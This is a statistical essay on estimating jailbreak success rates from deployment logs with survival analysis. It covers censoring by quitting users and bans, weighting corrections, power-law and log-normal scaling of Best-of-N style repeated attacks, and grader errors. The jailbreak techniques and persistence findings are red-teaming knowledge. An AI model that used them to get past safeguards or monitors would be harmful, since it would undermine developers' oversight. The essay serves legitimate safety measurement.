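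Differences in difficulty can break the proportional-hazards assumption even when a safeguard works equally well on every goal. Suppose a safeguard halves the odds of failure on all goals in the two-group example, and users keep trying until they succeed. If the analyst pools the goals, the odds on attempt 1 are 0.59 times what they were without the safeguard. On attempt 5 they are 1.54 times what they were, so the safeguard appears to do harm. It has protected many easy goals through the first four attempts, and these are still there to fail on the fifth. Without the safeguard, nearly all the users still trying have hard goals. (The next section explains why this makes the pooled hazard fall.)

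Stratifying by goal solves the problem by giving each goal its own baseline hazard. The analyst then compares a run only with other runs at the same goal, which gives the correct factor of one half. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to separate the effect of an attacker's language from the difficulty of the task. Its tasks came from an existing benchmark, whereas deployment logs do not include a list of goals. A goal that only one user pursued adds nothing to a stratified comparison. Broader strata, such as fraud or weapons, keep more of the data but leave easy and hard goals mixed together.

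In *Survival Analysis*, the statistician David Freedman objects to how routinely researchers fit such models. He argues that the models are rarely informative, even in randomised trials, and that researchers should use simpler methods first. That seems right for logs too. In the safeguard example, a pair of Kaplan-Meier curves for the pooled goals would correctly show that, after any number of attempts, fewer goals had failed with the safeguard than without it.

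### When users with hard goals quit first

Suppose that in the two-group example, all 1,000 users with hard goals quit after one unsuccessful attempt, while the 1,000 with easy goals keep trying. Users may see no point in continuing after a flat refusal, but try again after a partial answer.

| Attempt | Trying, easy goals | Trying, hard goals | Failures | Kaplan-Meier survival | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
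| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 510 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 2 | 500 | 0 | 250 | 0.373 | 0.615 |
| 3 | 250 | 0 | 125 | 0.186 | 0.548 |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of ASR@3 is 81%, but it would have been 45% if everyone had persisted. The estimate is too high because the method assigns the 990 people who quit the same 50% chance of success per attempt as the people who stayed, when their real chance was 1%. A raw count of successful users gives 44%, which is much closer, but only because the model would have refused nearly all of the quitters anyway.

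Statisticians call this informative censoring, because someone's departure is a clue to what would have happened next. (Topol also calls the censoring at ten tries informative, but means only that surviving ten tries is evidence of robustness.) Dermatologists face the same problem when studying how long patients stay on a drug. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* explains that patients whose treatment is not working are more likely to move to another hospital, and are also the most likely to stop the drug.

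The error can't be detected from the table, because the same counts would arise if all goals were alike, with a hazard of 25.5% on the first attempt and 50% on each later one, and 990 users had quit for reasons unrelated to their goals. In that case, Kaplan-Meier would be exactly right. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that some model with independent quitting can perfectly reproduce any pattern of failures and departures. A good fit is therefore no evidence that quitting was independent. Cox calls the independence assumption "rather strong" and says that testing it takes supplementary information.

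The end of the log can cause informative censoring even if nobody quits. Suppose an analyst extracts the log on 31 March, and the developer released a safer model on 25 March. Users who started after the release faced the safer model, and their runs are short because the log ends. Kaplan and Meier describe a similar case, in which surgeons changed their technique five years before a study, so the new technique affected only patients with less than five years of follow-up. Analysts can avoid the problem by estimating separate curves for users who started before and after the change.

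Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*, compared Kaplan-Meier estimates with the true survival curves in many invented populations and found large errors only when censoring was heavy and strongly related to risk. They also analysed 167 men in a prostate cancer study who had died of cardiovascular causes, treating deaths from heart attacks as the event and other deaths as censoring. Adjusting for eight patient characteristics moved the curve by less than 0.01. But informative quitting in a deployment log could easily meet both conditions for a large error. Many runs may end without a failure, and the chance of failure may vary between goals by a factor of 50 or more, as in the two-group example.

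### Giving extra weight to users who stay

Now suppose that only half of the users with hard goals quit after the first attempt. Then 500 users with easy goals and 495 with hard ones make a second attempt, with 250 and 4.95 expected failures respectively. The hazard is 254.95/995, or 25.6%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival through attempt 2 is 0.745 × 0.744 = 0.554, while the true value is 0.615.

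If the log shows which goals are hard, the analyst can correct the estimate. Half of the eligible hard-goal users stayed, so each user who stayed should count twice, once for herself and once for a user who left. The weighted number of users trying is 500 + 2 × 495 = 1,490, and the weighted number of failures is 250 + 2 × 4.95 = 259.9. The hazard falls to 17.4%, and survival returns to 0.615.

This is inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting. Each user's weight is one divided by the estimated probability that someone with the same history would still be trying. In the ten-user example, Kaplan-Meier split a departing user's weight equally among all the remaining users, whereas this method gives it to the remaining users who resemble her. If nothing in the log predicts quitting, all the weights are equal and cancel out of the hazard. Satten, Datta and Robins (2001) note in *Estimating the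 marginal survival function in the presence of time dependent covariates* that their version of the estimator then reduces to Kaplan-Meier.

The biostatistician James Robins developed the method in the early 1990s. Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, applied it to a trial of two drugs in which many patients had switched to the other drug or stopped treatment. Robins and Finkelstein censored patients when they switched or stopped, then used repeated health measurements to weight those who had kept to their treatment. The weighted analysis gave evidence that one of the drugs, Bactrim, lengthened survival.

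For a log, the analyst would make one row for each user and attempt. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* gives the steps for clinical visits, and they carry over directly:

1. Fit a logistic regression for the chance that a user quits after an attempt, given the attempt number and everything relevant in the log so far. This might include the subject of the request, the number of flat refusals and the grader's score for the last reply.
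2. Use the regression to predict each user's chance of quitting, q, after each attempt.
3. Multiply together 1/(1 − q) for all the user's earlier attempts. This is her weight on the current attempt.
4. Recompute each hazard as the weighted failures divided by the weighted number of users trying, and multiply as before.

Whether the repair works depends on what the log records. *Discussion of the Frangakis and Rubin Article* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Bonetti, 2001) requires that a person's chance of dropping out at any moment depend only on the recorded past, not on the unseen future. A user who stays because a friend has just sent him a better jailbreak violates this condition, since the log doesn't record the message. If the analyst cannot tell easy goals from hard ones, every user on attempt 2 gets the same weight, and the estimate stays at 0.554. The paper also describes "doubly robust" estimators,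 which combine a model of dropping out with a model of the failures themselves. Only one of the two models has to be right, but the condition on the recorded past must still hold.

Weights can also become very large. If half of the remaining hard-goal users quit after every attempt, only about two of the original 1,000 will make a tenth attempt, and each will have a weight of 512. Whether one of them succeeds then determines the estimate. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* (Su, Seaman and Yiu, 2022) describes a remedy called calibration, which chooses weights that make the remaining users match the original group on the recorded characteristics. Calibration can make the estimate more stable, but the estimate still depends on the few users who persisted.

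Weighting cannot correct for quitting when all the hard-goal users quit, because their probability of staying is zero and zero has no inverse. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists positivity, the requirement that people with every relevant history have some chance of remaining, among the method's assumptions. An analyst could assume that the model fails on 1% of second attempts at hard goals because it failed on 1% of first attempts, and this would give the right answer here. But the log has no second attempts at hard goals, so the analyst could not check this assumption, and the model might fail on every second attempt.

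New data can supply some of the missing outcomes. Robins and colleagues discuss a design in which researchers track down a random sample of the patients who dropped out. The nearest equivalent for a log would be to have testers continue a random sample of the abandoned runs. If they continued 99 of the 990, each would count ten times, and the expected estimate would return to 0.615. The testers would have to try as hard and as skilfully as the users would have, and finish the runs they were given. Robins and colleagues warn that if many people in the follow-up sample cannot be found, treating them as ordinary censored cases can severely bias the result.

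### Bans

A ban after a failure doesn't distort the curve, because the run has already ended. But a ban before any failure censors the run, and may well shift the estimate in the opposite direction from quitting. Suppose a developer monitors for replies that come close to giving dangerous help and bans the users who receive them. Those users are the most likely to succeed on their next attempt, as Ben may have been when the developer banned him at goal 3.

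In the two-group example, suppose nobody quits, but the developer bans every easy-goal user whose first attempt is unsuccessful. Only hard-goal users remain after that attempt, with a hazard of 1%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of ASR@3 is then 27%, compared with 45% for the same model without bans and 81% when the hard-goal users quit. If the bans catch only half of those easy-goal users, estimated survival at attempt 2 is 0.664, compared with 0.615 without bans.

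Slud and Rubinstein calculated errors in both directions for a less extreme population of five equal groups with failure rates from 1 to 5. When the groups most likely to fail also left fastest, as with bans, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of survival was 31% at a point where true survival was 20%. When the groups least likely to fail left fastest, as with discouraged users, the estimate was 9%. In each case, about two-thirds of the subjects left before a failure.

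Whether the 27% is wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. The developer may want to know how many people obtain a dangerous output from the service as it runs, bans included. In the example, a simple count gives 530 of 2,000 users within three attempts, or 26%. A ban is then a competing risk, meaning one of several ways in which a run can really end, which a later section covers. The 45% estimates what the model would do if nobody intervened. That estimate matters if banned users can open new accounts, or if the developer plans to offer the same model somewhere with weaker monitoring.

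In one respect, bans are easier to analyze than quitting, because the developer knows the rule that triggers them. The log may contain all the reasons for a ban, but it does not contain a user's reasons for losing interest. Medical trials sometimes have a similar structure. *Doubly robust estimator of risk in the presence of censoring* concerns a Japanese trial of a cholesterol drug in which about 10% of patients were censored early, and their departure could depend on measurements taken during the trial.

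But a strict rule violates positivity. If the developer bans every user whose reply scores above 0.9 on some scale of danger, nobody with such a score remains to represent those who were banned. A partly random rule would leave some. For example, if the developer immediately banned a random 80% of high-scoring users, each of the other 20% could be counted five times. Developers might reasonably refuse to let likely attackers continue for the sake of a statistic, in which case testers could continue the banned users' runs.

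### Bounds when the reasons for leaving are unknown

Even if the analyst knows nothing about why people left, the data put bounds on ASR@5. In the ten-user example, four people quit before attempt 5. If all four would have met only refusals, ASR@5 is 50%, the raw count. If all four would have succeeded by then, it is 90%. Any assumption about quitting gives an answer within these bounds, but the data alone cannot narrow them. Slud and Rubinstein attribute the general form of the bounds to A. V. Peterson, who published them in 1976.

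The bounds are often too wide to be useful, so Slud and Rubinstein propose an intermediate assumption. The analyst assumes that, at any given attempt, the odds of a failure for someone who has quit would have been ρ times the odds for someone still trying. A ρ of 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate, while zero and infinity give the worst-case bounds.

With ρ = 2, the two users who quit after attempt 1 have odds of 1/2 instead of 1/4 on attempt 2, and 2 instead of 1 on attempt 5. They survive both attempts with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.22. The two who quit after attempt 3 face only attempt 5 and survive with probability 1/3. Including the one user who was observed to survive, the estimated survival rate is (1 + 2 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.33)/10 = 0.21, so ASR@5 is 79%. The same calculation with ρ = 1/2 gives 65%. An analyst who believes that quitters' odds were between half and twice those of the others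 can report a range of 65% to 79% instead of 50% to 90%.

The narrower range depends on that belief being correct. In the two-group example where all the hard-goal users quit, limits of one half and two give an ASR@3 between 72% and 88%, but the true value is 45% because the quitters' odds were about a hundredth of the others'. The worst-case bounds of 44% and 94% contain the true value, near the lower end. A factor of two is probably far too narrow for goals that range from trivial to almost impossible, unless the analyst has first grouped the goals by difficulty.

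Analysts can also combine weights and bounds. Scharfstein and Robins (2002), in *Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring*, first adjust for the recorded causes of censoring, then vary the assumed strength of any remaining dependence and report how far the curve moves. For a log, an analyst would weight by subject, refusals and scores, then ask how different the quitters would have to be in other ways to change the conclusion. If one model still looks safer than another at every plausible strength, the uncertainty about quitting does not affect that comparison.

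### When old logs are deleted

If a developer deletes its logs after, say, 30 days, they may also lack the beginning of a run. A user who started before the cut-off appears partway through his run if he is still trying, but does not appear at all if he succeeded quickly. Statisticians call this left truncation.

Suppose all 2,000 users in the two-group example persist, and the developer has deleted the first two attempts of half of them, 500 from each group. Of these 1,000 users, 385 succeeded within two attempts and are missing from the log. The other 615 appear from attempt 3. If a counter on each account preserves the attempt number, the analyst knows that these 615 survived two attempts and might count them from attempt 1. The log would then seem to cover 1,615 users, of whom 385, all from the half with complete records, succeeded by attempt 2. That is 24%, while the true figure is 38%.

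*Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls this an immortality bias. The 615 users count as being at risk on attempts 1 and 2, but they had to survive both to appear in the log. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* describes the same error in studies that patients join some time after diagnosis, where it also makes survival look better than it is.

The correction is to count each user only from their first logged attempt. The hazards on attempts 1 and 2 then come from the 1,000 users with complete records, and the 615 late arrivals join on attempt 3, when 615 of the others are also still trying. This gives the correct survival at attempt 2, 0.615. Kaplan and Meier's method needs no new formula for this, because they treat late arrivals as negative losses, which add to the number at risk.

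Without a counter, the analyst cannot make the correction, because a late arrival's third attempt looks like a first. In the example, the apparent failure rate on first attempts would be 20% instead of 25.5%. The analyst could limit the study to accounts opened after the cut-off, whose runs must be complete, but new accounts may belong to a different kind of user.

Counting from the first visible attempt also assumes that the late arrivals resemble the users with complete records who have survived as long. They may differ if people pursued harder goals in the earlier month. In simulations with two groups of patients, *Estimating survival parameters under conditionally independent left truncation* found that estimates using only this correction became more biased as the differences between the groups affected survival more. Weighting one group to match the other kept the bias low. As with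 quitting, the weights can use only characteristics that the developer has kept.

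## Why the chance of failure seems to fall with each retry

In the two-group example, the chance of failure on every attempt is 50% for easy goals and 1% for hard ones. But if everyone keeps trying, the hazard for the log as a whole is 25.5% on attempt 1, 17.4% on attempt 2, 4.0% on attempt 5 and 1.1% on attempt 10. Someone who saw only these figures might think the model becomes more resistant as a user persists, or that it is vulnerable only for the first few attempts.

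The hazard falls because easy goals drop out of the pool sooner than hard ones. By attempt 5, about 60 of the 1,000 easy goals remain, compared with about 960 of the hard ones, so the average mostly reflects the hard goals.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) collects many cases of this kind. For example, released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person's risk may be falling, but the same curve appears if some people have reformed, others have not, and nobody's risk changes. In the paper's numerical version, 80% of the population has a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01. The population's hazard starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01.

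Randomised experiments don't remove the effect. Vaupel and Yashin describe a treatment that lowers frail patients' risk by a fixed amount and does nothing for robust ones. Its benefit seems to fade because both arms of the trial end up with mostly robust patients. A safeguard that works only on easy goals could likewise seem to wear off after a few attempts.

### A continuous range of difficulty

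Real goals have more than two levels of difficulty. The Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, is a common way to describe a continuous range. The share of goals whose chance of failure is near p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and the average chance is a/(a + b). A small a means that many goals have a chance of failure close to zero.

The hazard follows in two steps. A goal with chance p survives t − 1 attempts with probability (1 − p)^(t−1). Multiplying the distribution by this probability gives p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b+t−2), which is another Beta distribution with b + t − 1 in place of b. The hazard on attempt t is the average chance among the survivors, so

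h(t) = a / (a + b + t − 1).

Every refusal adds one to the denominator, although no goal has become any harder. Statisticians call this the beta-geometric model. Multiplying the survival chances for successive attempts, as in the previous section, gives

ASR@N = 1 − b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

The table uses a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation.

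| N | Hazard on attempt N | ASR@N | ASR@N if every goal had the average chance | Per-attempt rate if users give up after N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 40.7% | 61.4% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 73.6% | 99.99% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 89.4% | 100% | 0.5% |

If every goal had the average chance of failure, nearly all would fail within 100 attempts, but here a quarter have not failed by then. The per-attempt failure rate keeps falling as users make more attempts before giving up, and because a is below 1, it falls toward zero. The average number of attempts to a first failure is then infinite, because a few almost impossible goals take so many attempts.

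For large N, the formula simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a),

where C depends on a and b and is 1.69 here. This is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of surviving goals by the same factor, 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4.

The power law comes from the hardest goals. After N attempts, the survivors are roughly the goals whose chance is below 1/N. In the example, 30% of goals have a chance below 1%, and 26% survive 100 attempts; 12% have a chance below 0.1%, and 11% survive 1,000. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* proves that, although each goal's survival falls exponentially, under mild conditions the average follows a power law if and only if the distribution of chances follows one near zero.

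### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Running thousands of attempts at every harmful request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed SABER, a method for predicting ASR@N from a smaller test. They make n attempts at each request, count the successes k, and fit a Beta distribution to the counts.

A simpler method averages 1 − (1 − k/n)^N over the requests, where k/n is each request's observed success rate. If a request never succeeded in the test, this formula gives it no chance of success however many more attempts are made. In the example above, 26% of requests have not succeeded after 100 attempts, so the simpler method can't predict an ASR@1000 above 74% on average, when the true figure is 89%.

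SABER allows for the possibility that a request with no successes has a small chance rather than none. If chances follow a Beta distribution, the probability of k successes in n attempts is

C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b) / B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is again the number of ways to choose k things from n, and B is the beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution add up to one. This is the beta-binomial likelihood. SABER chooses the a and b that make the counts for all the requests, taken together, most probable.

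Feng and colleagues then offer three ways to predict ASR@N. The "plug-in" estimator puts the fitted a and b into the power-law formula. The "anchored" estimator starts from the success rate in the test and uses only a:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^a.

With an ASR@100 of 73.6% and a = 0.4, this predicts an ASR@1000 of 89.5%, which is almost exactly right. Anchoring also reduces some of the error if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta. The third estimator doesn't use the Beta distribution and instead fits a straight line to the success curve on logarithmic scales.

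The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, with three attacks, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, the anchored estimator predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. These are the averages of the twelve results the paper lists, though its introduction gives 1.25 for SABER and its discussion of one chart gives 1.8 against 9.4. The anchored estimator's largest error was 6 points. Nine of its twelve predictions were too low and two were too high, which matters for the dispute described below.

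The same tests show why a ranking of attacks needs to state the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals did worse on the first attempt than one that adds a suffix written by a specially trained model. The random attack overtook the suffix attack at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffix attack. Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

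The Beta model explains how this can happen. An attack with a = 1 and b = 19 has an average chance of 5%, well below the 9.1% in the table, but it has fewer nearly hopeless goals. It moves ahead at attempt 23 and reaches 84% after 100 attempts, compared with 74%. A larger a therefore means that persistence pays off faster. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite in one passage, but their own formula gives this result.)

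### Fitting the model to a log

Feng and colleagues suggest that an online service could apply SABER to the uneven data its users generate. To simulate such data, they gave each request a random number of attempts between 1 and 100 and predicted ASR@200 for GPT-4.1 mini. The plug-in estimator's errors ranged from 0.3 to 5.8 points, while the simple method's ranged from about 8 to 20.

The number of attempts per request was random in that simulation, but in a log users choose it, often by stopping at the first failure. As an earlier section showed, this stopping rule distorts averages of users' own rates, but it doesn't bias the fit of a and b. A run that stops at its first failure on attempt n has probability p(1 − p)^(n−1), while exactly one failure in n planned attempts has probability n × p(1 − p)^(n−1). The extra factor n doesn't involve a or b, so the same values maximise both likelihoods.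 *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* recommends a different distribution, the beta-negative binomial, for data collected this way, but it gives the same estimates when a plain Beta distribution is fitted by maximum likelihood.

Quitting and bans can still bias the fit if they depend on difficulty that the logs don't record, just as they bias the Kaplan-Meier estimate. A fit also describes only the mix of goals, attack methods, model and grader that produced the data. Feng and colleagues warn that every prediction may change if the mix of requests shifts.

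### The dispute over the shape of the curve

The power law for jailbreaks began as an observation in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent randomly altered versions of 159 harmful requests to the leading models of the time, trying up to 10,000 versions of each and stopping when one worked. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of requests succeeded within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Across most models, the negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts. When the success rate is close to 100%, that logarithm nearly equals the share of requests that have not yet succeeded, so this is approximately the same law as the Beta model's.

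Hughes and colleagues fitted curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to forecast the final success rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for the models with the highest final rates. Llama 3 8B's success rate, however, rose faster than any power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* attributes this to the lack of very hard requests, since every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts.

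Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a more general formula. They find that the share of surviving requests after k attempts is proportional to

k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The first factor is the power law, and the second is an exponential decline that eventually dominates if μ is above zero, meaning that even the safest request has some minimum chance of failure. If that minimum is 0.1%, for example, almost no request will survive 10,000 attempts. Halder and colleagues found power laws when they sampled models without an attack or with a weak one, and the exponential factor when they added strings designed to break the model's refusals. A stronger GPT model followed the power law even under attack, but the small Llama 3.2 3B did not.

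In a third account, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the power law and this explanation of the exponential decline. It borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle escapes from a trap by crossing a barrier of random height. Each request has a barrier, and each change to its wording adds another. The resulting chances of failure approximately follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law, so the exponent grows slowly as N increases and persistence becomes increasingly effective.

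Biroli tested this on small open models with 400 requests, fitting curves to at most 100 alterations per request and checking them against up to 10,000. On one model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at the second attempt to above 2 somewhere between the 100th and 1,000th, with no sign of levelling off. On two models, the trap model's predictions of the surviving share were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model.

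Biroli attributes the exponential decline to the limited number of requests. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once nearly all the others have failed, the curve follows that request's exponential decline. In random subsets of the 400, the decline began later when the subset was larger. This is good evidence for Biroli's explanation in these models, though it doesn't rule out a real minimum elsewhere. Halder and colleagues' contrast between weak and strong attacks fits either explanation, because a stronger attack also makes the hardest request in a finite set easier.

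The choice of model matters most beyond the range of the data. The next table compares the earlier Beta model, a log-normal model and a Beta model with an added minimum. In the log-normal model, the median chance is 3.2% and one standard deviation is a factor of about ten. In the last column, every attempt has an extra 0.1% chance of failure.

| Attempts | Beta (power law) | Log-normal | Beta with a 0.1% minimum |
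|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 94% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

These curves would be hard to tell apart using a log in which nobody tries more than 100 times. After 10,000 attempts, however, about 42, 7 and 0 of every 1,000 goals would remain unachieved. A developer relying on the power law would expect almost any attacker to fail at a few goals, while the other two curves imply that a sufficiently patient attacker achieves nearly all of them.

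Power-law forecasts seem to underestimate how often attackers succeed. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success rates were high, most of SABER's were also too low, and Biroli's measurements suggest the same problem. None of this evidence comes from a deployment log or from the strongest current models. SABER's forecasts seem accurate enough to be useful for ten times as many attempts. For a hundred times as many, it would be safer to report a range from several curves.

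The right way to fit the Beta distribution is disputed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* had to add a third parameter, the largest chance any request can have, because most real chances were well below 100%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that an earlier method for estimating such a parameter has no principled basis.

### How the grader can bend the curve

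The last column of the table could also describe a model with no minimum chance of failure. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, every attempt has at least a 0.1% chance of being recorded as a failure, however safe the model is. Over 1,000 attempts per goal, the grader would record at least one failure on 63% of the goals on which the model never fails.

The choice of grader made a large difference in Biroli's experiments. One automatic grader flagged 4.4% of replies, while a stricter one flagged 0.3% of the same replies. A blind human check found that only 14% of the replies flagged by the first grader were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. According to the first grader's labels, the smaller of the two main models had failed on even the hardest request after about 100 attempts, but the curve fitted to the stricter grader's labels put that point at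 about 20,000.

When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same requests repeatedly without changing them, a check for stock refusal phrases counted a success on every request, twice as many as their model-based grader counted. They leave open whether the extra successes from repetition reflect real compliance or incoherent replies wrongly graded as successes, though their manual review suggests that much of the compliance is real.

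Grader errors can also flatten a curve. When Hughes and colleagues' grader raised a false alarm, the attack on that request stopped. They later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and reclassified the false alarms as unsuccessful, but didn't resume the attempts. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, this produced a plateau that wrongly suggested a limit to the attack. Deployment logs could show the same pattern if false alarms trigger automatic bans.

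### What a log cannot settle

Suppose a log contains only runs that stop at the first failure, and its hazards exactly match those of the Beta(0.4, 4) model. The goals may differ in difficulty, each with a constant chance of failure per attempt. Or all goals may have the same chance of failure, which really falls from 9.1% on attempt 1 to 0.4% on attempt 100, perhaps because users try their best ideas first. Both explanations predict the same number of first failures on every attempt, so a larger log wouldn't show which is right.

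Attackers may be improving even when the hazard falls. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil takes more and more drilling. Geologists may be getting steadily better, but earlier geologists have already found the large and obvious fields.

Suppose that users in the two-group example learn from each refusal. On easy goals, their chance of success rises by 5 percentage points per attempt, from 50% on attempt 1 to 70% on attempt 5. On hard goals, it rises by 1 point per attempt, from 1% to 5%. Each user's chance rises with every attempt, yet the overall hazard drops from 25.5% on attempt 1 to 7.2% on attempt 5. If the improvement continues at the same pace, the hazard starts to rise after attempt 6, but many users may have left by then.

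The rising chances in this example could equally come from the model, which might become more likely to comply as the user keeps arguing in a long conversation, even if the arguments get no better. The log would look the same if attackers learned, if the model became more compliant, or if both happened to a smaller degree.

A rising hazard is more informative than a falling one, because a mixture of goals with constant chances can only produce a hazard that falls or stays level. If the hazard clearly rises and neither the grader nor the pattern of quitting explains it, something must be changing during the runs. Such a change is still possible if the hazard doesn't rise. Vaupel and Yashin say that a useful clue to hidden differences is a mismatch between the population's curve and what theory or other evidence suggests about individuals. A script that sends an identical request to an unchanged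 model in a new conversation each time has a constant chance by design, which isn't guaranteed with human attackers. If the hazard falls across many such scripted requests, differences in difficulty are the natural explanation.

An experiment can distinguish some of these explanations by making every planned attempt, including those after a failure. The table gives the two explanations' predictions for the Beta(0.4, 4) hazards.

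| Chance of failure | Goals differ, chances constant | Goals identical, chances falling |
|---|---|---|
| On attempt 2, after a refusal on attempt 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| On attempt 2, after a failure on attempt 1 | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| On attempt 100, among all goals | 9.1% | 0.4% |

Logs of runs that stop at the first failure provide data for only the first row, where the predictions agree. The second row differs because a goal that has just failed is probably easy. The third differs because easy goals remain in the experiment after they fail, so the average chance of failure stays at 9.1% unless something about the attempts changes.

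Fixing the number of attempts doesn't by itself show whether the attacker is learning or the model is becoming more likely to fail as the conversation goes on. Starting a new conversation for each attempt prevents earlier messages from affecting the model, and using wordings prepared in advance prevents the attacker from applying what they learn. Comparing these conditions with ordinary conversations would show how much each effect contributes, but only for the attackers in the experiment.

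The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that one of their attacks had sent the same text 100 times to a model set to temperature zero with a fixed seed, so they had recorded the same attempt repeatedly, apart from small variations in the computation. In such data, some goals almost always fail and others almost never do, which an analyst could mistake for an extreme range of difficulty. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking how many of the replies to each request are distinct. A low number can indicate this fault but doesn't prove it, because a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

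## How one kind of failure hides another

The curves in the last two sections treat every failure alike, but some attackers will accept any of several kinds. Suppose people are trying to get an embarrassing screenshot from a company's chatbot. On each attempt, the chatbot has a 5% chance of insulting the user (kind A) and a 1% chance of revealing a customer's address (kind B), but it never does both at once. Users stop when they get either. A is five times as likely as B on each attempt, so B ends only about 17% of the runs that end in a failure.

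The developer then stops the insults. Users who would have quit after getting an insult now keep trying, and 63% of them get an address within 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100). The table shows the expected results for 1,000 users who give up after 100 attempts.

| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16,632 | 63,397 |
| Runs that end in an insult | 832 | 0 |
| Runs that end in a leak | 166 | 634 |
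| Leaks per attempt | 1% | 1% |

The number of leaks almost quadruples, even though the chatbot leaks exactly as readily as before. Most attackers used to get an insult from the chatbot and leave before they got a leak. Someone who counts incidents might mistakenly blame the fix.

### Two questions about the same failure

Statisticians call A and B competing risks because whichever happens first ends the run and keeps the other from being observed. Each has a cause-specific hazard, the probability of that kind of failure on attempt t given no earlier failure of any kind. B's hazard is 1% on every attempt, both before and after the fix.

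The cumulative incidence of B is the share of runs that have ended in B by attempt t. To reach B on attempt j, a run must first survive j − 1 attempts without either kind of failure, so

F_B(t) = S(0) × h_B(1) + S(1) × h_B(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_B(t),

where h_B is the cause-specific hazard and S is the probability of surviving both kinds. The formula takes its hazards from one kind of failure and its survival from all of them. When analysts estimate both from data in which some people leave early, they call the result the Aalen-Johansen estimator. *Primary FSGS is not associated with worse kidney outcome* uses it for kidney failure, with death as the competing event.

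In the Kaplan-Meier example with ten users, suppose two of the three who succeeded on attempt 1 got an insult and the third got a leak. Suppose also that the user who succeeded on attempt 2 got an insult and the one who succeeded on attempt 5 got a leak.

| Attempt | Users trying | Survival so far | Insults | Leaks | Added to F_A | Added to F_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
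| 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The two incidences add up to 72%, which is the ASR@5 that the Kaplan-Meier method gave for these users.

An analyst interested only in leaks might instead run Kaplan-Meier on the leaks and treat each insult as ordinary censoring, as if the user had stopped trying. That gives an estimated leak rate of 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. The same procedure for insults gives 36%. The two estimates add up to 91%, although only 72% of goals fail in any way.

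*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that figures like the 55% describe an ideal world in which the other events don't exist. Such a figure may be the right one for a developer who is about to fix the insults. In the 5% and 1% example, the method correctly predicts that 63% of users will get a leak after the fix.

Treating insults as censoring is correct there because every user has the same chances. Suppose instead that half of the users have an approach that produces insults on 10% of attempts and leaks on 2%, while the other half have an approach that never works. The averages are still 5% and 1%. But users in the first half soon get an insult and leave, so most of the users who remain have the approach that never works. This method now predicts leaks for 11% of users within 100 attempts, when the true figure after the fix would be 43%. As with quitting, the error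 can't be detected from the log. Testers could detect it by continuing a random sample of the runs that ended in an insult.

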